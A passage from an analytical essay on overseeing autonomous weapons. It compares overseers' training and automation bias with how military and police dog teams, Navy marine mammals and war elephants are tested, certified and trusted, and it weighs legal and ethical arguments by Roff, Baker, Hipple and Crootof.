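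Ramos was misled by trusting other soldiers whose reports agreed, not by a weapon. The West Point cadets also changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI. Deferring to confident advice is therefore a general human weakness, and replacing a machine's recommendation with a colleague's does not remove it.

Human fatigue is a good reason to use software that points out contradictions, and to let a weapon act alone if it has performed better than tired soldiers in comparable conditions. It is a weaker reason to release weapons from supervision in general, because a human makes that decision too, and an overseer who has been awake for 20 hours may misjudge the weapon as badly as Ramos misjudged the ridge. Where possible, rested people should set the operating limits before the mission, and the tired overseer should be allowed to tighten them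 but not loosen them.

### What overseers should practise

The Pentagon's directive requires training for operators and commanders, but the mistakes described above suggest that overseers should specifically study cases in which their weapon, or one like it, went wrong, using the screens they will see in combat. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Memorizing past failures is evidently not enough, because according to Hawley, crews in later tests still made similar mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

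Hawley recommends long, hands-on practice with difficult and varied cases. According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory deliberately spoke of "expertise" instead of "training". By expertise they meant the ability to think critically about an unfolding situation. Developing it requires experienced mentors and, above all, time, but the Army has tended to move Patriot crews to other jobs before they become proficient.

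Overseers also need practice in refusing. If every drill ends with a launch, they learn that launching is the right answer. In some drills the correct decision should be a recall, preferably while a commander is pressing for the strike. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a machine's advice, and cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overreliance among people planning healthy meals. But in their own study, participants had as much time as they wanted to answer before the robot spoke, and most still gave way when it disagreed.

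Those participants could not check who was right because the symbol had disappeared. An overseer should have a way to check, such as a fresh reconnaissance picture, and should practise using it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to verify a machine's output independently.

Instructors should also add unannounced faults to simulations and exercises with unarmed weapons. If a weapon errs once in 500 decisions and an overseer sees 50 decisions a shift, a real error will appear about once every ten shifts. Adding two faults to every shift would give the overseer a reason to keep checking. Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate aids supports this indirectly, but it does not show that the extra alertness would last into combat.

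The faults would also measure the overseer's performance. An overseer who catches all 20 probably misses fewer than 14% of such faults, at 95% confidence. Instructors must also count unnecessary refusals, because an overseer who refuses every attack would catch every fault but make the weapon useless.

After a software update, overseers need a refresher, because the weapon may now make different mistakes. Suppose the old version often missed distant radars, and the new one finds them but sometimes mistakes a weather radar for a hostile one. An overseer used to the old version would still be watching for missed radars. Replaying the same recorded missions through both versions would show the difference in an afternoon. The case for refreshers is based more on this reasoning than on experiments.

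There is less support for teaching overseers about AI in general. Kahn and colleagues found that a stronger background in AI did not predict fewer automation-bias errors among the people they studied, after accounting for other differences between them. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction could make some people rely on AI more. Practice with the particular weapon is probably more useful.

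Commanders who approve exceptions need this practice too. Horowitz told Schneider that he worries most about senior leaders who know little about AI, because the training, procedures and incentives that guide operators do not necessarily apply to them. The overseer of the radar hunt might ask a general for permission to search a larger area, and that general may never have seen the munition fail.

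## How handlers and courts judge when an animal can be trusted

Dog handlers make a similar decision whenever they let a patrol dog off the leash. The dog may bite someone, and once it is running, its handler can stop it only by shouting. The handler still supervises the dog by following it and can call it back, but only if the dog obeys. Armed forces and police test in some detail whether it does.

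### Clearing a dog to work off the leash

A US Air Force squadron supplies dogs to all the American armed services and trains their handlers. Its trainers need dogs that are willing to bite but will stop when told. If a patrol dog grows too friendly and extra attack drills do not help, supervisors may reject it.

The Department of the Air Force's *Military Working Dog Program* (2022) lists tasks that a dog and its handler must pass together within 90 days of becoming a team, and at least once a year afterwards. The critical ones include these:

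| Test | What the dog must do |
|---|---|
| Obedience | Obey "sit", "down", "heel" and "stay" at 50 feet, with at most one correction per five commands |
| Gunfire | Keep working while the handler and another person fire about 12 blank rounds |
| False run | Stay in place, off the leash, while a person comes as close as three feet |
| Bite and hold | Chase a person on command, bite, and hold on for at least 10 seconds, until told to let go |
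| Stand-off | Chase a person on command, then break off when called, without biting, whatever the person does |

The stand-off tests whether the handler can call the dog off mid-attack. Police dogs take a similar test under the United States Police Canine Association's *General Rules and Definitions Governing Certification*. A decoy in padding starts 30 yards away and runs. The handler sends the dog and may call it back once the dog has crossed a line 18 yards out. Judges deduct points for extra commands.

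A team needs 70% of the points for obedience and 70% for criminal apprehension, which includes the recall, but the recall has no pass mark of its own. A team can lose 102 of the 340 apprehension points and still pass, so a dog with a poor recall could apparently be certified if it did everything else well. However, a team cannot be certified if the handler has to drag the dog off the decoy in any of the three biting exercises. IPCA's *Patrol Dog Certification* (2018), from another certifying body, instead scores every event as pass or fail, including a call-off on the way to the target. This design is safer because good heeling does not make up for a failure to stop.

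Even passing a call-off test is weak evidence if the dog is tested only once, because a dog that ignores the command to stop one time in ten would still pass 90% of the time. A training log can provide much stronger evidence. If a dog practised the call-off every week for a year and always stopped, its handler could claim with 95% confidence that it ignores fewer than about 6% of such calls, at least in places like the training ground.

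If a dog fails any of the Air Force's critical biting or call-off tests, the squadron commander must order in writing that nobody release it against a person until it has retrained and passed again. It may still search for drugs or explosives. A dog that cannot tolerate gunfire may not work at all.

To pass certification, detection dogs must find 95% of explosive samples or 90% of drug samples. At least every 180 days, testers hide two or more samples of each substance and also set one search with nothing hidden. Two samples of each of the nine explosives on the Air Force's list make 18, so a dog that misses one fails. Finding all 18 shows, at 95% confidence, only that the dog misses fewer than about 15% of samples. The one empty search is even weaker evidence about false alerts, because a dog that falsely alerts in half of all empty searches would pass it half the time.

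All these results apply to a dog and its handler as a team. Washington State requires handlers to take the test with their assigned dog, according to CJTC's *Scoresheet Packet Patrol Canine Team* (2020). The Air Force repeats the detection demonstration every year and whenever the handler changes. It warns that a dog whose handler is killed will perform much worse if it is quickly put to work with someone else. In *Insights from the field*, an interview study, one handler contrasts the dog with a gun, which fires the same way for whoever holds it.

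Teams also have to keep practising. The National Police Canine Association's *Standards For Training And Certifications Manual* recommends at least 16 hours of training a month. An Air Force dog loses its certification if it goes 30 days without training on one of the substances it is trained to detect. The USPCA requires a team that fails to complete a period of documented retraining before it tries again, which makes it harder for a poor team to retake the test until it passes by luck.

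### What the handler watches

The Air Force describes a dog's bodily signs most clearly for the gunfire test. Barking, slouching and a tucked tail are acceptable. A dog fails if it tries to flee, which counts as fear, or tries to bite the weapon, the handler or anyone nearby, which counts as aggression.

Handlers also check their dogs' health every day and watch for conditions that change their behaviour. A dog that is not used to people may bite anyone who comes close, and many dogs become protective when their handler is in danger. Stray animals and rubbish distract the dogs. A dog team is much less effective after an hour at a fixed post.

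Before releasing a dog to bite, the handler must make sure the dog has identified the right person. If there is time, the handler shouts a warning and tells bystanders to stand still. The other conditions mostly concern the scene. The handler may not release the dog at someone in a crowd, or at someone out of sight unless the dog is searching an unoccupied building. If children are present, the handler may release the dog only as a last resort short of deadly force.

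After releasing the dog, the handler follows as closely as possible and watches both the dog and the person. If the person stops, surrenders or disappears from view, the handler must call the dog off. A dog that has just bitten someone is agitated and may bite its handler, so the handler keeps it on a leash until it is calm enough to obey "heel" and "stay".

The signs are subtler when a dog is searching for a scent. The handler has to recognise a trained alert, such as sitting down, or a change in the dog's behaviour. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* points out that a handler who misses the sign may leave a bomb in place, while one who sees a sign that isn't there may cause a needless emergency. Handlers in the interview study said they often use their experience with that particular dog to judge an ambiguous response.

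If an Air Force dog shows strong interest in a spot but does not alert, its handler notes the location for bomb-disposal staff. The rules forbid handlers from using a second dog to confirm an alert. A second dog could add evidence, but it would also bring another team close to a possible bomb, and nobody would know what to do if the dogs disagreed.

### *Florida v. Harris*

Courts have to decide how much of this evidence to accept. In 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris was visibly nervous and refused a search, so Wheetley walked a drug-detection dog called Aldo around the truck. Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the five drugs that Aldo could detect, but he found 200 pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail,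 Wheetley stopped the truck again. Aldo alerted at the same door, but Wheetley searched the truck and found nothing of interest.

American police may search a vehicle if they have probable cause, which means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. Florida's supreme court held that Wheetley lacked probable cause. It required the state to produce a set of records, including records showing how often Aldo had alerted in the field when there were no drugs, but Wheetley had recorded only the alerts that led to arrests.

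In 2013 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. The opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, rejected the checklist and accepted Aldo's training as sufficient evidence of his reliability. Aldo had completed a 120-hour course with another handler and a 40-hour refresher with Wheetley, and the two practised four hours a week. The monthly logs showed that Aldo always found the hidden drugs. His certification from a private company had expired before the first stop, but the court held that recent, successful training could be enough without a certificate.

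Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, preferred controlled tests to field records. In a test, the people who hid the drugs know whether the dog is right, while field records can be wrong in both directions. If a dog fails to alert to a car with drugs in it, the officer usually doesn't search the car and never learns of the mistake. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, because the drugs were well hidden or had left a smell behind. Harris regularly used methamphetamine and could have left its odour on the door handle.

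That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a controlled test does not show how often alerts are right on the road. That depends on how common drugs are, just as the munitions' share of wrong matches depended on the traffic. If a dog alerts to 90% of cars with drugs and 5% of cars without them, 82% of its alerts are right when one car in five has drugs, but only 27% are right when one in fifty does. Harris's nervousness presumably made drugs more likely in this case, but an officer who took a dog around every car in a car park would have much weaker grounds for trusting an alert.

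The court also argued, less convincingly, that police have a strong incentive to train dogs well because false alerts waste their time. But even a false alert gives an officer who already wants to search a car the legal grounds to do so.

Certification creates only a presumption that a dog is reliable, and defendants can challenge it. They can argue that the standards were lax or the methods faulty, that the dog was working in unfamiliar conditions, or that the officer cued the dog, perhaps unintentionally. They can also cite the dog's field record. Harris's lawyers raised most of these challenges too late. At the Supreme Court they questioned whether Aldo's training had included enough blind tests, in which the handler does not know where the drugs are, but the justices would not consider this because the lawyers had not raised it at trial. The question was fair, since Wheetley had hidden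 the drugs for the weekly exercises. EPIC, a privacy group, had asked the court to require background research and national standards, which might have settled such questions in advance.

### When the handler expects a find

Two years before the ruling, *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) reported an experiment suggesting that cueing was a real danger. The researchers tested 18 teams of handlers and drug or explosives dogs. Each team did two sets of four short searches, making 144 searches across all teams. In two of the four set-ups, the researchers falsely told the handlers that red paper marked a target scent. Two set-ups contained decoys, sausage and tennis balls, to attract the dogs. No drugs or explosives were present in any search, so every alert was a mistake.

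The handlers reported 225 alerts, about one and a half per search, according to NORML's *Drug Dogs More Likely To ‘False Report’* (2011), a campaign group's summary. Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs* quotes a passage from the paper saying that the total number of alerts did not differ between the set-ups but their location did, with more alerts at the paper markers than at the sausage and tennis balls. The handlers' belief therefore mainly affected where the alerts occurred.

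The handlers may have cued the dogs by slowing down or staring near the paper. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* compares such cueing to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to count but was reading the faces of the people watching. Working off the leash reduces a handler's influence but does not remove every cue, according to the review. Alternatively, the handlers may have seen alerts where they expected them, even though the dogs did nothing special. Because the handlers reported the alerts themselves, the totals don't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, the error is the reverse of automation bias, because the person's belief shapes the detector's result.

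The study tested only eighteen teams, and because its searches had nothing to find, it cannot show whether a handler's belief also affects a dog's ability to detect real drugs. In announcing the study, the university said that further research was needed to identify the factors at work (UC Davis Health, 2011). K9 Nose Work Blog's *Is Your K9 Nose Work Dog Working You* (2014), a hobbyist's page, describes an experiment with contrary results, posted by the dog trainer Roger Abrantes. The dogs found the target scents whatever their handlers believed. False alerts increased when handlers expected a scent, but not by a statistically significant amount.

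The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. A dog can find real drugs regardless of its handler's opinion and still give false alerts when there is nothing to find. A non-significant increase also doesn't show that there was no effect, particularly if the experiment was small. Under either result, the remedy is to test the team when nobody in the room, including the handler, knows where the samples are, and to include many searches with no samples.

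### The Navy's dolphins and sea lions

The US Navy has trained marine mammals since 1959. It had about 75 dolphins and 30 sea lions in May 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *Kamikaze Dolphins* (2026). The dolphins use their natural sonar to find mines in shallow or cluttered water where electronic sonar works poorly, and the sea lions attach recovery lines to equipment on the seabed (NIWC Pacific's *Marine Mammal Program*). Both animals also help guards detect unauthorised swimmers.

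Unlike patrol dogs, mine-hunting animals work out of sight. Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* (2016) describes how the trainer, who is also the handler, sends the animal into open water, where it adapts to what it meets without further direction. The trainer needs training and certification too. Because nobody can watch how the animal searches, trainers have to rely on its record and on checking the result. A diver can check by going down to a marker on the seabed and seeing whether there is a mine.

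The U.S. Navy says it has never trained its marine mammals to injure people or to carry weapons against ships. Its *NMMP FAQ*, archived in 2004, explains that dolphins cannot tell enemy vessels, divers and swimmers from friendly ones, so it "would not be wise to give that kind of decision authority" to them. The dolphins mark every swimmer in the area, and people decide who is an enemy. The animals leave before security forces arrest a swimmer or divers disarm a mine.

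This arrangement makes the animals' ignorance fairly harmless, because guards only waste some time if a dolphin marks a friendly diver. But the division of labour may not always have been so clear. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) reports that dolphins in the earlier programme learned to trap enemy divers in leg cuffs that dragged them to the surface. Such a dolphin would have seized a diver before anyone had identified them, although guards could have released a friendly diver afterwards.

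Outsiders cannot fully check the Navy's denial, because the programme's missions were secret until the early 1990s. In May 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would neither confirm nor deny that the United States had "kamikaze dolphins". ClearanceJobs concluded that it probably does not. The Navy's stated reason is still credible, because in giving it the Navy admits a weakness in its own animals.

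### Failures in new conditions

Certified animals can miss a target that has changed only slightly. *Canine Olfaction*, a review, cites an experiment by Lazarowski and Dorman in which 87% of dogs that had learned to detect potassium chlorate missed at least one of four explosive mixtures containing it. Dorman and colleagues found a similar problem with ammonium nitrate mixed with powdered aluminium, which some dogs detected no better than chance. Potassium chlorate and ammonium nitrate are both on the Air Force's list, so a dog could score 100% on the pure substances and still miss a home-made bomb. Dogs that train on mixtures tend to do better, and the Air Force allows trainers to add home-made explosives to the exercises.

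The most famous failure of this kind involves the war elephants that the Macedonian king Antigonus Gonatas brought to his siege of the Greek city of Megara in about 266 BC. The defenders are supposed to have covered pigs in pitch, set them alight and driven them at the elephants, which ran in all directions when the pigs shrieked. Antigonus afterwards kept his elephants with pigs to get them used to the noise.

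The story comes from Polyaenus, who wrote about four centuries after the siege and whose collection of military tricks is on the website Attalus. Bad Ancient's *Were pigs set on fire to fight elephants?* rates the general claim that Greeks and Romans used burning pigs "half true", and Time mentions scholars who think it is a misreading of tales about catapulting flaming carcasses over the walls. Feldman and colleagues, who use the episode to illustrate unpredictable AI, write that the panic broke the siege, but Polyaenus does not mention this. If the story is true, the new training addressed only the elephants' fear of pigs, and they remained as likely as before to panic at other surprises.

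The evidence is better for the battle at the Hydaspes, a river in the Punjab, where Alexander the Great fought King Porus in 326 BC. In *The Anabasis of Alexander*, Arrian writes that the fighting squeezed Porus's elephants into a narrow space. Macedonian javelins had killed most of the drivers and wounded some of the animals. The elephants then charged soldiers on both sides. Porus's troops, packed in around them, suffered badly, while the Macedonians had room to step back. Feldman and colleagues place this scene in Alexander's battle with Darius in 331 BC, but Arrian places it at the Hydaspes.

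Only their drivers could control the elephants, and the drivers were easy to kill. Feldman and colleagues retell a later case from 1023, when saboteurs drugged the drinking water of Mahmud of Ghazni's elephants. The elephants rampaged through the camp, but their drivers were still alive and led them into the forest to recover. These episodes do not prove that elephants were generally useless in war, and kings went on collecting them for generations after the Hydaspes. Ancient writers made the unreliable elephant a stock theme, and some historians think that later Roman attitudes influenced at least one account of Alexander's opinion of elephants.

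The Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War are the weakest evidence among these cases. In the popular version, which ClearanceJobs repeats, the Red Army trained dogs to carry explosives under tanks but practised with its own diesel vehicles. German tanks ran on petrol, so in battle the dogs ran towards the Soviet ones. ClearanceJobs cites no records or historian for this. Dogs would plausibly prefer the kind of tank they had trained with, but they could have recognised it by its look or sound, not only by the smell of its fuel.

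### Who is liable for the harm

An old common-law rule called scienter, from the Latin for "knowingly", makes an animal's keeper liable for harm it does if the keeper knew it was dangerous. Feldman and colleagues cite the rule as evidence that people have long expected handlers to control dangerous animals. Traditionally, the injured person did not have to prove that the keeper had been careless. The law presumed that keepers of naturally dangerous species, such as elephants, knew of the danger, but a person bitten by a dog had to show that the keeper knew it tended to bite. Many places have since replaced or modified the rule by statute.

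The keeper of a patrol dog could hardly claim not to know that it might bite, because its training records show that it bites on command. But when a handler orders the bite, the question is usually whether the handler was right to do so. The Air Force treats releasing a dog to bite as less-lethal force, which must be a last resort and reasonable in the circumstances. The squadron commander must follow the procedures for the discharge of a non-lethal weapon even if nobody is hurt. Even if the handler was wrong to order the bite, an injured person may be unable to collect damages from the government or the handler, since both may have legal immunities that a private dog owner lacks.

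## Whether judgements about animals carry over to weapons

Some writers argue that people who accept patrol dogs and mine-hunting dolphins should accept autonomous weapons on similar terms. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Armed forces already let trained animals act where their handlers cannot see or fully control them.
2. Nobody can fully predict what these animals will do.
3. The practice is acceptable because training, certification, qualified handlers and limits on the task keep the risk low.
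4. Autonomous weapons can be at least as predictable as the animals, and armed forces can put them under similar safeguards.
5. So armed forces may let autonomous weapons act out of sight too.

The first two premises are true of the Navy's dolphins and, for short periods, of dogs. The third is incomplete. A dolphin's mistakes do little harm because it only marks a swimmer or a mine, and people decide what to do next. If that is the main reason the practice is acceptable, the same safeguards could be insufficient for a weapon. Whether the fourth premise is true depends on the weapon. A munition that follows a fixed rule is probably easier to predict than a dog, but an image classifier in unfamiliar terrain may not be.

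### Roff, Baker and Hipple

In a 2016 essay published by Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff compared autonomous weapons with the Navy's dolphins and sea lions. Roff points out that the animals already work the way supporters of autonomous weapons want machines to work. They carry out a commander's intent, adapt to what they meet, operate without communications and leave the important decisions to people. Roff has told several governments that the programme is an example of meaningful human control, because animal and trainer form a team in which the human is responsible for training, certification and assignment.

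A dog or dolphin stays reliable only through constant practice with its handler, and Roff expects the same of any weapon that learns and adapts. An army could not store such a weapon in a warehouse like an ordinary shell. A traditional legal review would not be enough either, because the weapon would keep changing. Roff thinks states would have to limit these weapons in time, distance and space.

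The example fits only the looser definitions of meaningful human control, because a trainer can't step in while the animal is out of sight. The animal also only searches. If the overseer of the radar hunt copied the Navy's arrangement, the munition would find a radar, fly out of the jamming and report the position, and a person would then decide whether to attack. The flight from the middle of the box to the edge would take 100 seconds, during which a radar truck driving at 40 km an hour could move just over a kilometre. The force would miss some targets because of the delay, but the arrangement is feasible, and it keeps the human decision that makes the dolphins' errors tolerable.

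The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker uses dogs to test objections to autonomous weapons. If an objection applies equally to a working dog, and nobody objects to the dog, the objection may be weaker than it sounds. In *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021), Baker concludes that some of the most common objections are overstated, misguided or dependent on outside circumstances. In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), he extends the case to trust, control, accountability, motives and dignity, and concludes that even together these concerns do not justify a ban.

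Baker's other comparison is with mercenaries, whom people also distrust because of what does or doesn't motivate them. Baker starts from three complaints that later philosophers drew from Machiavelli: mercenaries are not bloodthirsty enough, they may seize power, and they fight for the wrong reasons. Baker replies to the first two that a reluctant fighter is ineffective but not immoral, and that national armies are at least as tempted to seize power. The third complaint is the most relevant to weapons, which have no motives. A dog does not fight for a just cause either, so anyone who objects to a weapon for this reason has to explain why the dog is different.

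This is a fair test of consistency, but it assumes that people have thought about using dogs as weapons. Baker knows of no published objection to the practice, apart from concern for the dogs. That may be because the practice is harmless, or because dogs so seldom kill anyone that few ethicists have considered it. Even if Baker is right about a ban, an overseer still has to decide whether to release a particular weapon on a particular day.

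The naval officer Matthew Hipple draws the most permissive conclusion. He opens his 2017 Strategy Bridge essay, *Autonomous Weapons*, by observing that a military dog meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood treat this as a flaw in the definition, but Hipple treats it as a precedent. He traces war dogs back to about 600 BC, when King Alyattes of Lydia set them on invaders, and concludes that "history has taught us not to be afraid."

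Hipple also argues that machines are easier to control than dogs. Engineers choose a weapon's software, fail-safes and task, and can mass-produce a good design. A dog acts on instinct and on training that varies between animals and may fail at a critical moment. Since armies have used self-guiding machines for a century, Hipple thinks the only open question is how much to entrust to them. He opposes a ban because it would hold back Western forces without stopping Russia or China.

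His claim about control is convincing for a timer or a fixed list of radar signals. It is much less convincing for an image classifier, because engineers choose the training pictures but not the features that the software learns to rely on. The 2,600-year history is also weaker evidence than he thinks. It shows that armies found dogs useful, but they have found landmines useful too, and for most of that period no treaty protected civilians.

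### Crootof's reply

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that animals are in many ways the closest match for autonomous weapons. Both can act independently and unpredictably, unlike ordinary weapons, but neither can learn the law of war or form the intent that a war crime requires, as soldiers can. People manage an animal's independence through training and its unpredictability by limiting its use.

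The choice of comparison can settle a legal question before anyone has argued it. The legal test for a weapon is whether someone could use it lawfully, and the test for a soldier is whether the soldier acts lawfully. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants passes the first test, since a commander could use it where there are no civilians, but it fails the second. Crootof observes that campaigners and their opponents both switch between the two comparisons as it suits them, and admits to having done so too.

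Crootof finds almost no international law about animals that could be applied to autonomous weapons. The Geneva Conventions were written on the assumption that all members of an armed force are human. The only mention of animals in warfare that Crootof finds in a treaty on the law of war is a ban on booby-traps attached to animals or their carcasses. That ban belongs to the same convention under which states are now discussing autonomous weapons. If a war dog carried explosives under a school bus by mistake, it is unclear whom the law would hold responsible. One scholar whom Crootof cites suggests holding the handler responsible. Medieval courts sometimes tried the animal, and more than once sentenced a pig to death for killing a child.

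Crootof's second objection is that the comparison makes weapons seem more independent than they are. An animal always keeps some will of its own, even if people coerce or trick it. But engineers can rewrite a weapon's algorithms, operators can switch it to a mode in which it needs their approval, and an enemy can hack it and take complete control. The comparison also suggests a single creature with a body, whereas an autonomous weapon might be a network of sensors and drones, or malware that copies itself.

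The lack of treaty law is a serious problem for diplomats who want rules to copy, but it matters less to an overseer, who can learn more from national rules. The US Air Force's, for example, specify when a handler may release a dog and what follows a failed test. Crootof's objection about independence is sound as long as someone can communicate with the weapon. Once a munition has entered the jammed area, nobody on its own side can reprogram it or change its mode, so for the next half hour it is more independent than a patrol dog, which can still hear its handler shout.

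Crootof wants new law on how to train and review these weapons and on who is responsible for accidents. *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, a shorter version of the argument in Just Security, proposed a treaty on all "unconventional warfighters". Crootof would also make states strictly liable for what their autonomous weapons do, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. This closely resembles the old common-law rule for people who kept elephants, so domestic law on dangerous animals may be more useful here than the law of war.

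### Nine cues compared

A handler judges an animal by many separate cues, and each could carry over to weapons or not.

| Cue | Does the judgement carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training record | In part | Past results support predictions about similar conditions, but a weapon's record covers only one version of its software |
| Certification | Yes, as a procedure | Testers can require joint tests, pass marks and renewal dates for both |
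| Visible signs of confusion | No | Software can be wrong without any outward change |
| Obedience to recall | In part | A weapon can obey a radio order very consistently, but only if the order arrives |
| Bond with one handler | No | An operator needs to know the software version, not the individual weapon |
| Behaviour in novel settings | In part | Both need new tests in new places, but software may attack where a dog would hesitate |
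| Number of identical copies | No | Each dog has its own faults, while copies share theirs |
| Changes by update | No | A handler sees a dog change gradually, but an update can alter every weapon overnight |
| Harm done by one error | No | A handler can usually end a bite, but nobody can undo an explosion |

Certification carries over best because most of its procedures do not depend on what they test. The Air Force still allows a dog that fails a call-off test to search, but not to bite. Similarly, if a munition's shutdown failed in a trial, a military could remove the warhead and use the munition as a scout until engineers had fixed the fault.

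Training records are better evidence for weapons than for dogs in one respect, because a single record can cover every munition with the same software and equally sound hardware. To show with 95% confidence that each of 100 dogs fails in under 1% of trials, trainers would need about 300 trials without a failure per dog, or 30,000 in all. For 100 such munitions, about 300 in total would be enough. But a handler can also draw on what people know about dogs in general. If a dog has learned to ignore sheep, its handler can be fairly confident that it will ignore goats. A classifier that correctly ignores buses may still mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier, and the overseer could not predict this from its record with buses.

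A frightened dog usually shows its fear, so its handler can turn back in time. Software gives no such warning unless engineers build one in, and the alarm that Rainey and colleagues tested missed many errors. Handlers tend to assume that a calm animal is coping, but it would be dangerous to assume the same of a weapon that gives no warning, because it can be wrong without giving one.

New surroundings make this difference worse. Billings, Schaefer and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust*, note that an animal's instinct for self-preservation, which robots lack, sometimes overrides its training. This is partly an advantage for the weapon, because it will not panic as the war elephants did, but it also lacks the fear that makes animals stop. A dog may refuse to go on when it meets something strange, but a munition will dive at an unfamiliar transmitter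 if the signal is close enough to one in its library.

#### The handler and the individual animal

Dog handlers know the particular dogs they work with. *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (Cohen, Grimm and colleagues, 2025) describes security screening, where a handler often works only with specific dogs, while X-ray operators can rotate between machines because they have general expectations of the technology. Guide dogs show why handlers often can't switch between dogs as freely. Some guide dogs become more prone to pulling on the harness, and the people they lead learn to expect and correct it. According to *A Dog Handler Is not a Specialized VAB Mechanic!* (2025), the particular dog and person also help to shape how a team works in the French Army.

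Most autonomous weapons are more like the X-ray machine. Feldman and colleagues compare AI models with puppies from one litter, which differ from one another. The comparison works for models that engineers train separately from different random starting points, but a force that installs one of these models in a thousand drones has a thousand identical copies. An operator who has spent a year with one drone therefore knows the others about as well, apart from physical faults such as a bent fin.

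This would change if weapons kept learning in service, as Roff expects. Each weapon would develop its own way of behaving, and the crew overseeing it would gain something like a handler's knowledge of an animal, including things no test report contained. But testers could no longer apply one weapon's results to the rest.

#### Copies, updates and the size of a mistake

If one dog bites the wrong person, its handler learns something about that dog but very little about the others in the kennel. If one autonomous weapon attacks the wrong person, that is evidence about every weapon running the same software. Hyökki, Phillips and colleagues cite earlier findings that people's trust in a group of robots is often fragile and depends heavily on the least reliable one. That reaction is roughly correct for copies of one program, though it would be unfair to a kennel of dogs.

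Software updates have no close parallel among animals. Dogs age, fall ill and pick up bad habits, but their handlers usually have time to notice. Giving a weapon a new recognition model overnight is more like replacing the dog.

A standard of reliability borrowed from animals could also be far too lenient, because a weapon's mistakes do more damage. Suppose a dog bites the wrong person in one release in 200, and each wrong dive by a munition hits a bus with 20 people aboard. The munition could make no more than one wrong dive in 4,000 searches if it is to harm no more people on average than the dog. Testers would need about 600 trials without an error to support the dog's error rate and about 12,000 to support the munition's. The munition would still do more harm at that rate, because many of its victims would die, while most of the dog's would only be bitten.

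### Do animals set a precedent for killing?

Working dogs seldom kill anyone. The closest match to an autonomous weapon is probably the combat assault dog, which accompanies special forces. Baker describes these dogs, usually wearing a camera, entering buildings ahead of the soldiers and attacking any armed person they find. The dog normally holds or distracts the person, and the soldiers do any killing. Baker suggests thinking of the dog as one part of a lethal system.

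Baker found one report of a dog that killed someone. In 2018, according to an unnamed source quoted in a newspaper, gunmen ambushed a British SAS patrol in northern Syria. The handler took off the dog's muzzle and sent it into a building where the shots were coming from. When the soldiers followed, they found a gunman dead from a bite to the throat and trails of blood leading out of the back. Baker calls the report unconfirmed.

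If the account is true, sending in the dog resembled releasing a weapon in some ways. The handler chose the building but not the person, and presumably could not see most of what happened inside. But someone in the building was shooting at the patrol, so the handler had strong, very recent evidence that it contained a lawful target. The soldiers were also close enough to follow within minutes. The overseer of the radar hunt has neither advantage. The blood trails suggest that the dog bit other people, about whom the account gives no information.

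Older attempts to use animals as weapons give even less support. During the Second World War, the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer a glide bomb by pecking at the image of an enemy ship. People would have chosen the target, and the pigeon would only have guided the bomb to it. Another American plan was to attach small napalm devices with timers to bats and drop the bats over Japanese cities, where they would roost in wooden houses and set the houses on fire. Some armed bats got loose at an American base and burned down a hangar. The United States used neither weapon in the war. The bats would have killed without supervision, but they would have burned whatever building they roosted in, which would plainly violate the rule of distinction today.

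A defender of the analogy could answer that it doesn't need an exact precedent, because police and soldiers already let dogs injure people, sometimes badly, and a serious injury differs from a death only in degree. This reply has some merit, since a society that thought only humans may ever decide to use force would not have patrol dogs. But under rules like the Air Force's, patrol dogs are a precedent for supervised force that people do not expect to kill. The radar hunt is unsupervised and uses a warhead, and the use of dogs doesn't justify either difference.

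The precedent also does little to answer the moral objection to these weapons. In an interview with UNSW, Baker's university, Baker says one of the two main arguments for a ban is that letting a machine choose to kill a human being is wrong, whatever the consequences. People who hold this view could consistently accept a dog that finds and holds a gunman, because a soldier still makes the decision to kill.

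### Trusting robots as people trust animals

Researchers studied animals as a model for trust in robots well before most of this debate, mainly because they had few experiments with robots to draw on. *Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams* (Phillips, Ososky and colleagues, 2012) proposed this model for military robots that would act with little supervision. It described a range of things human-animal teams can do, as a guide for people who design robots or train soldiers to work with them.

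In the same year, Billings and colleagues reviewed the evidence on trust between humans and animals for the US Army Research Laboratory. They found 166 publications, but most were about other matters, such as charitable trusts and animal testing. They kept 21 articles and one book chapter, of which twelve reported observations or experiments and ten were theoretical. Most dealt with pets or with horses and their riders. Only one was about police dogs and one about sled dogs, and none was about dogs in combat. In many, trust was a side issue.

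Billings and colleagues listed the factors that seemed to affect trust in animals and compared them with a similar list for robots. Both lists included the person's experience and training, the partner's performance and predictability, how physically close the two were, and how well they communicated. The researchers concluded that several aspects of trust in animals look like good models for trust in robots, but acknowledged that much of the work was theoretical or anecdotal and that nobody had thoroughly investigated how trust in an animal develops.

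The overlap between the lists is weaker support than it appears. Factors as broad as experience and performance would probably affect trust in a plumber too. More importantly, the review covered what makes people trust a partner, while an overseer needs to know whether that trust is justified. Trust can be misplaced because it depends partly on appearance, which is on both lists. Billings and colleagues cite research showing that people judge what an animal or robot can do partly by how it looks, even if its looks have nothing to do with its abilities.

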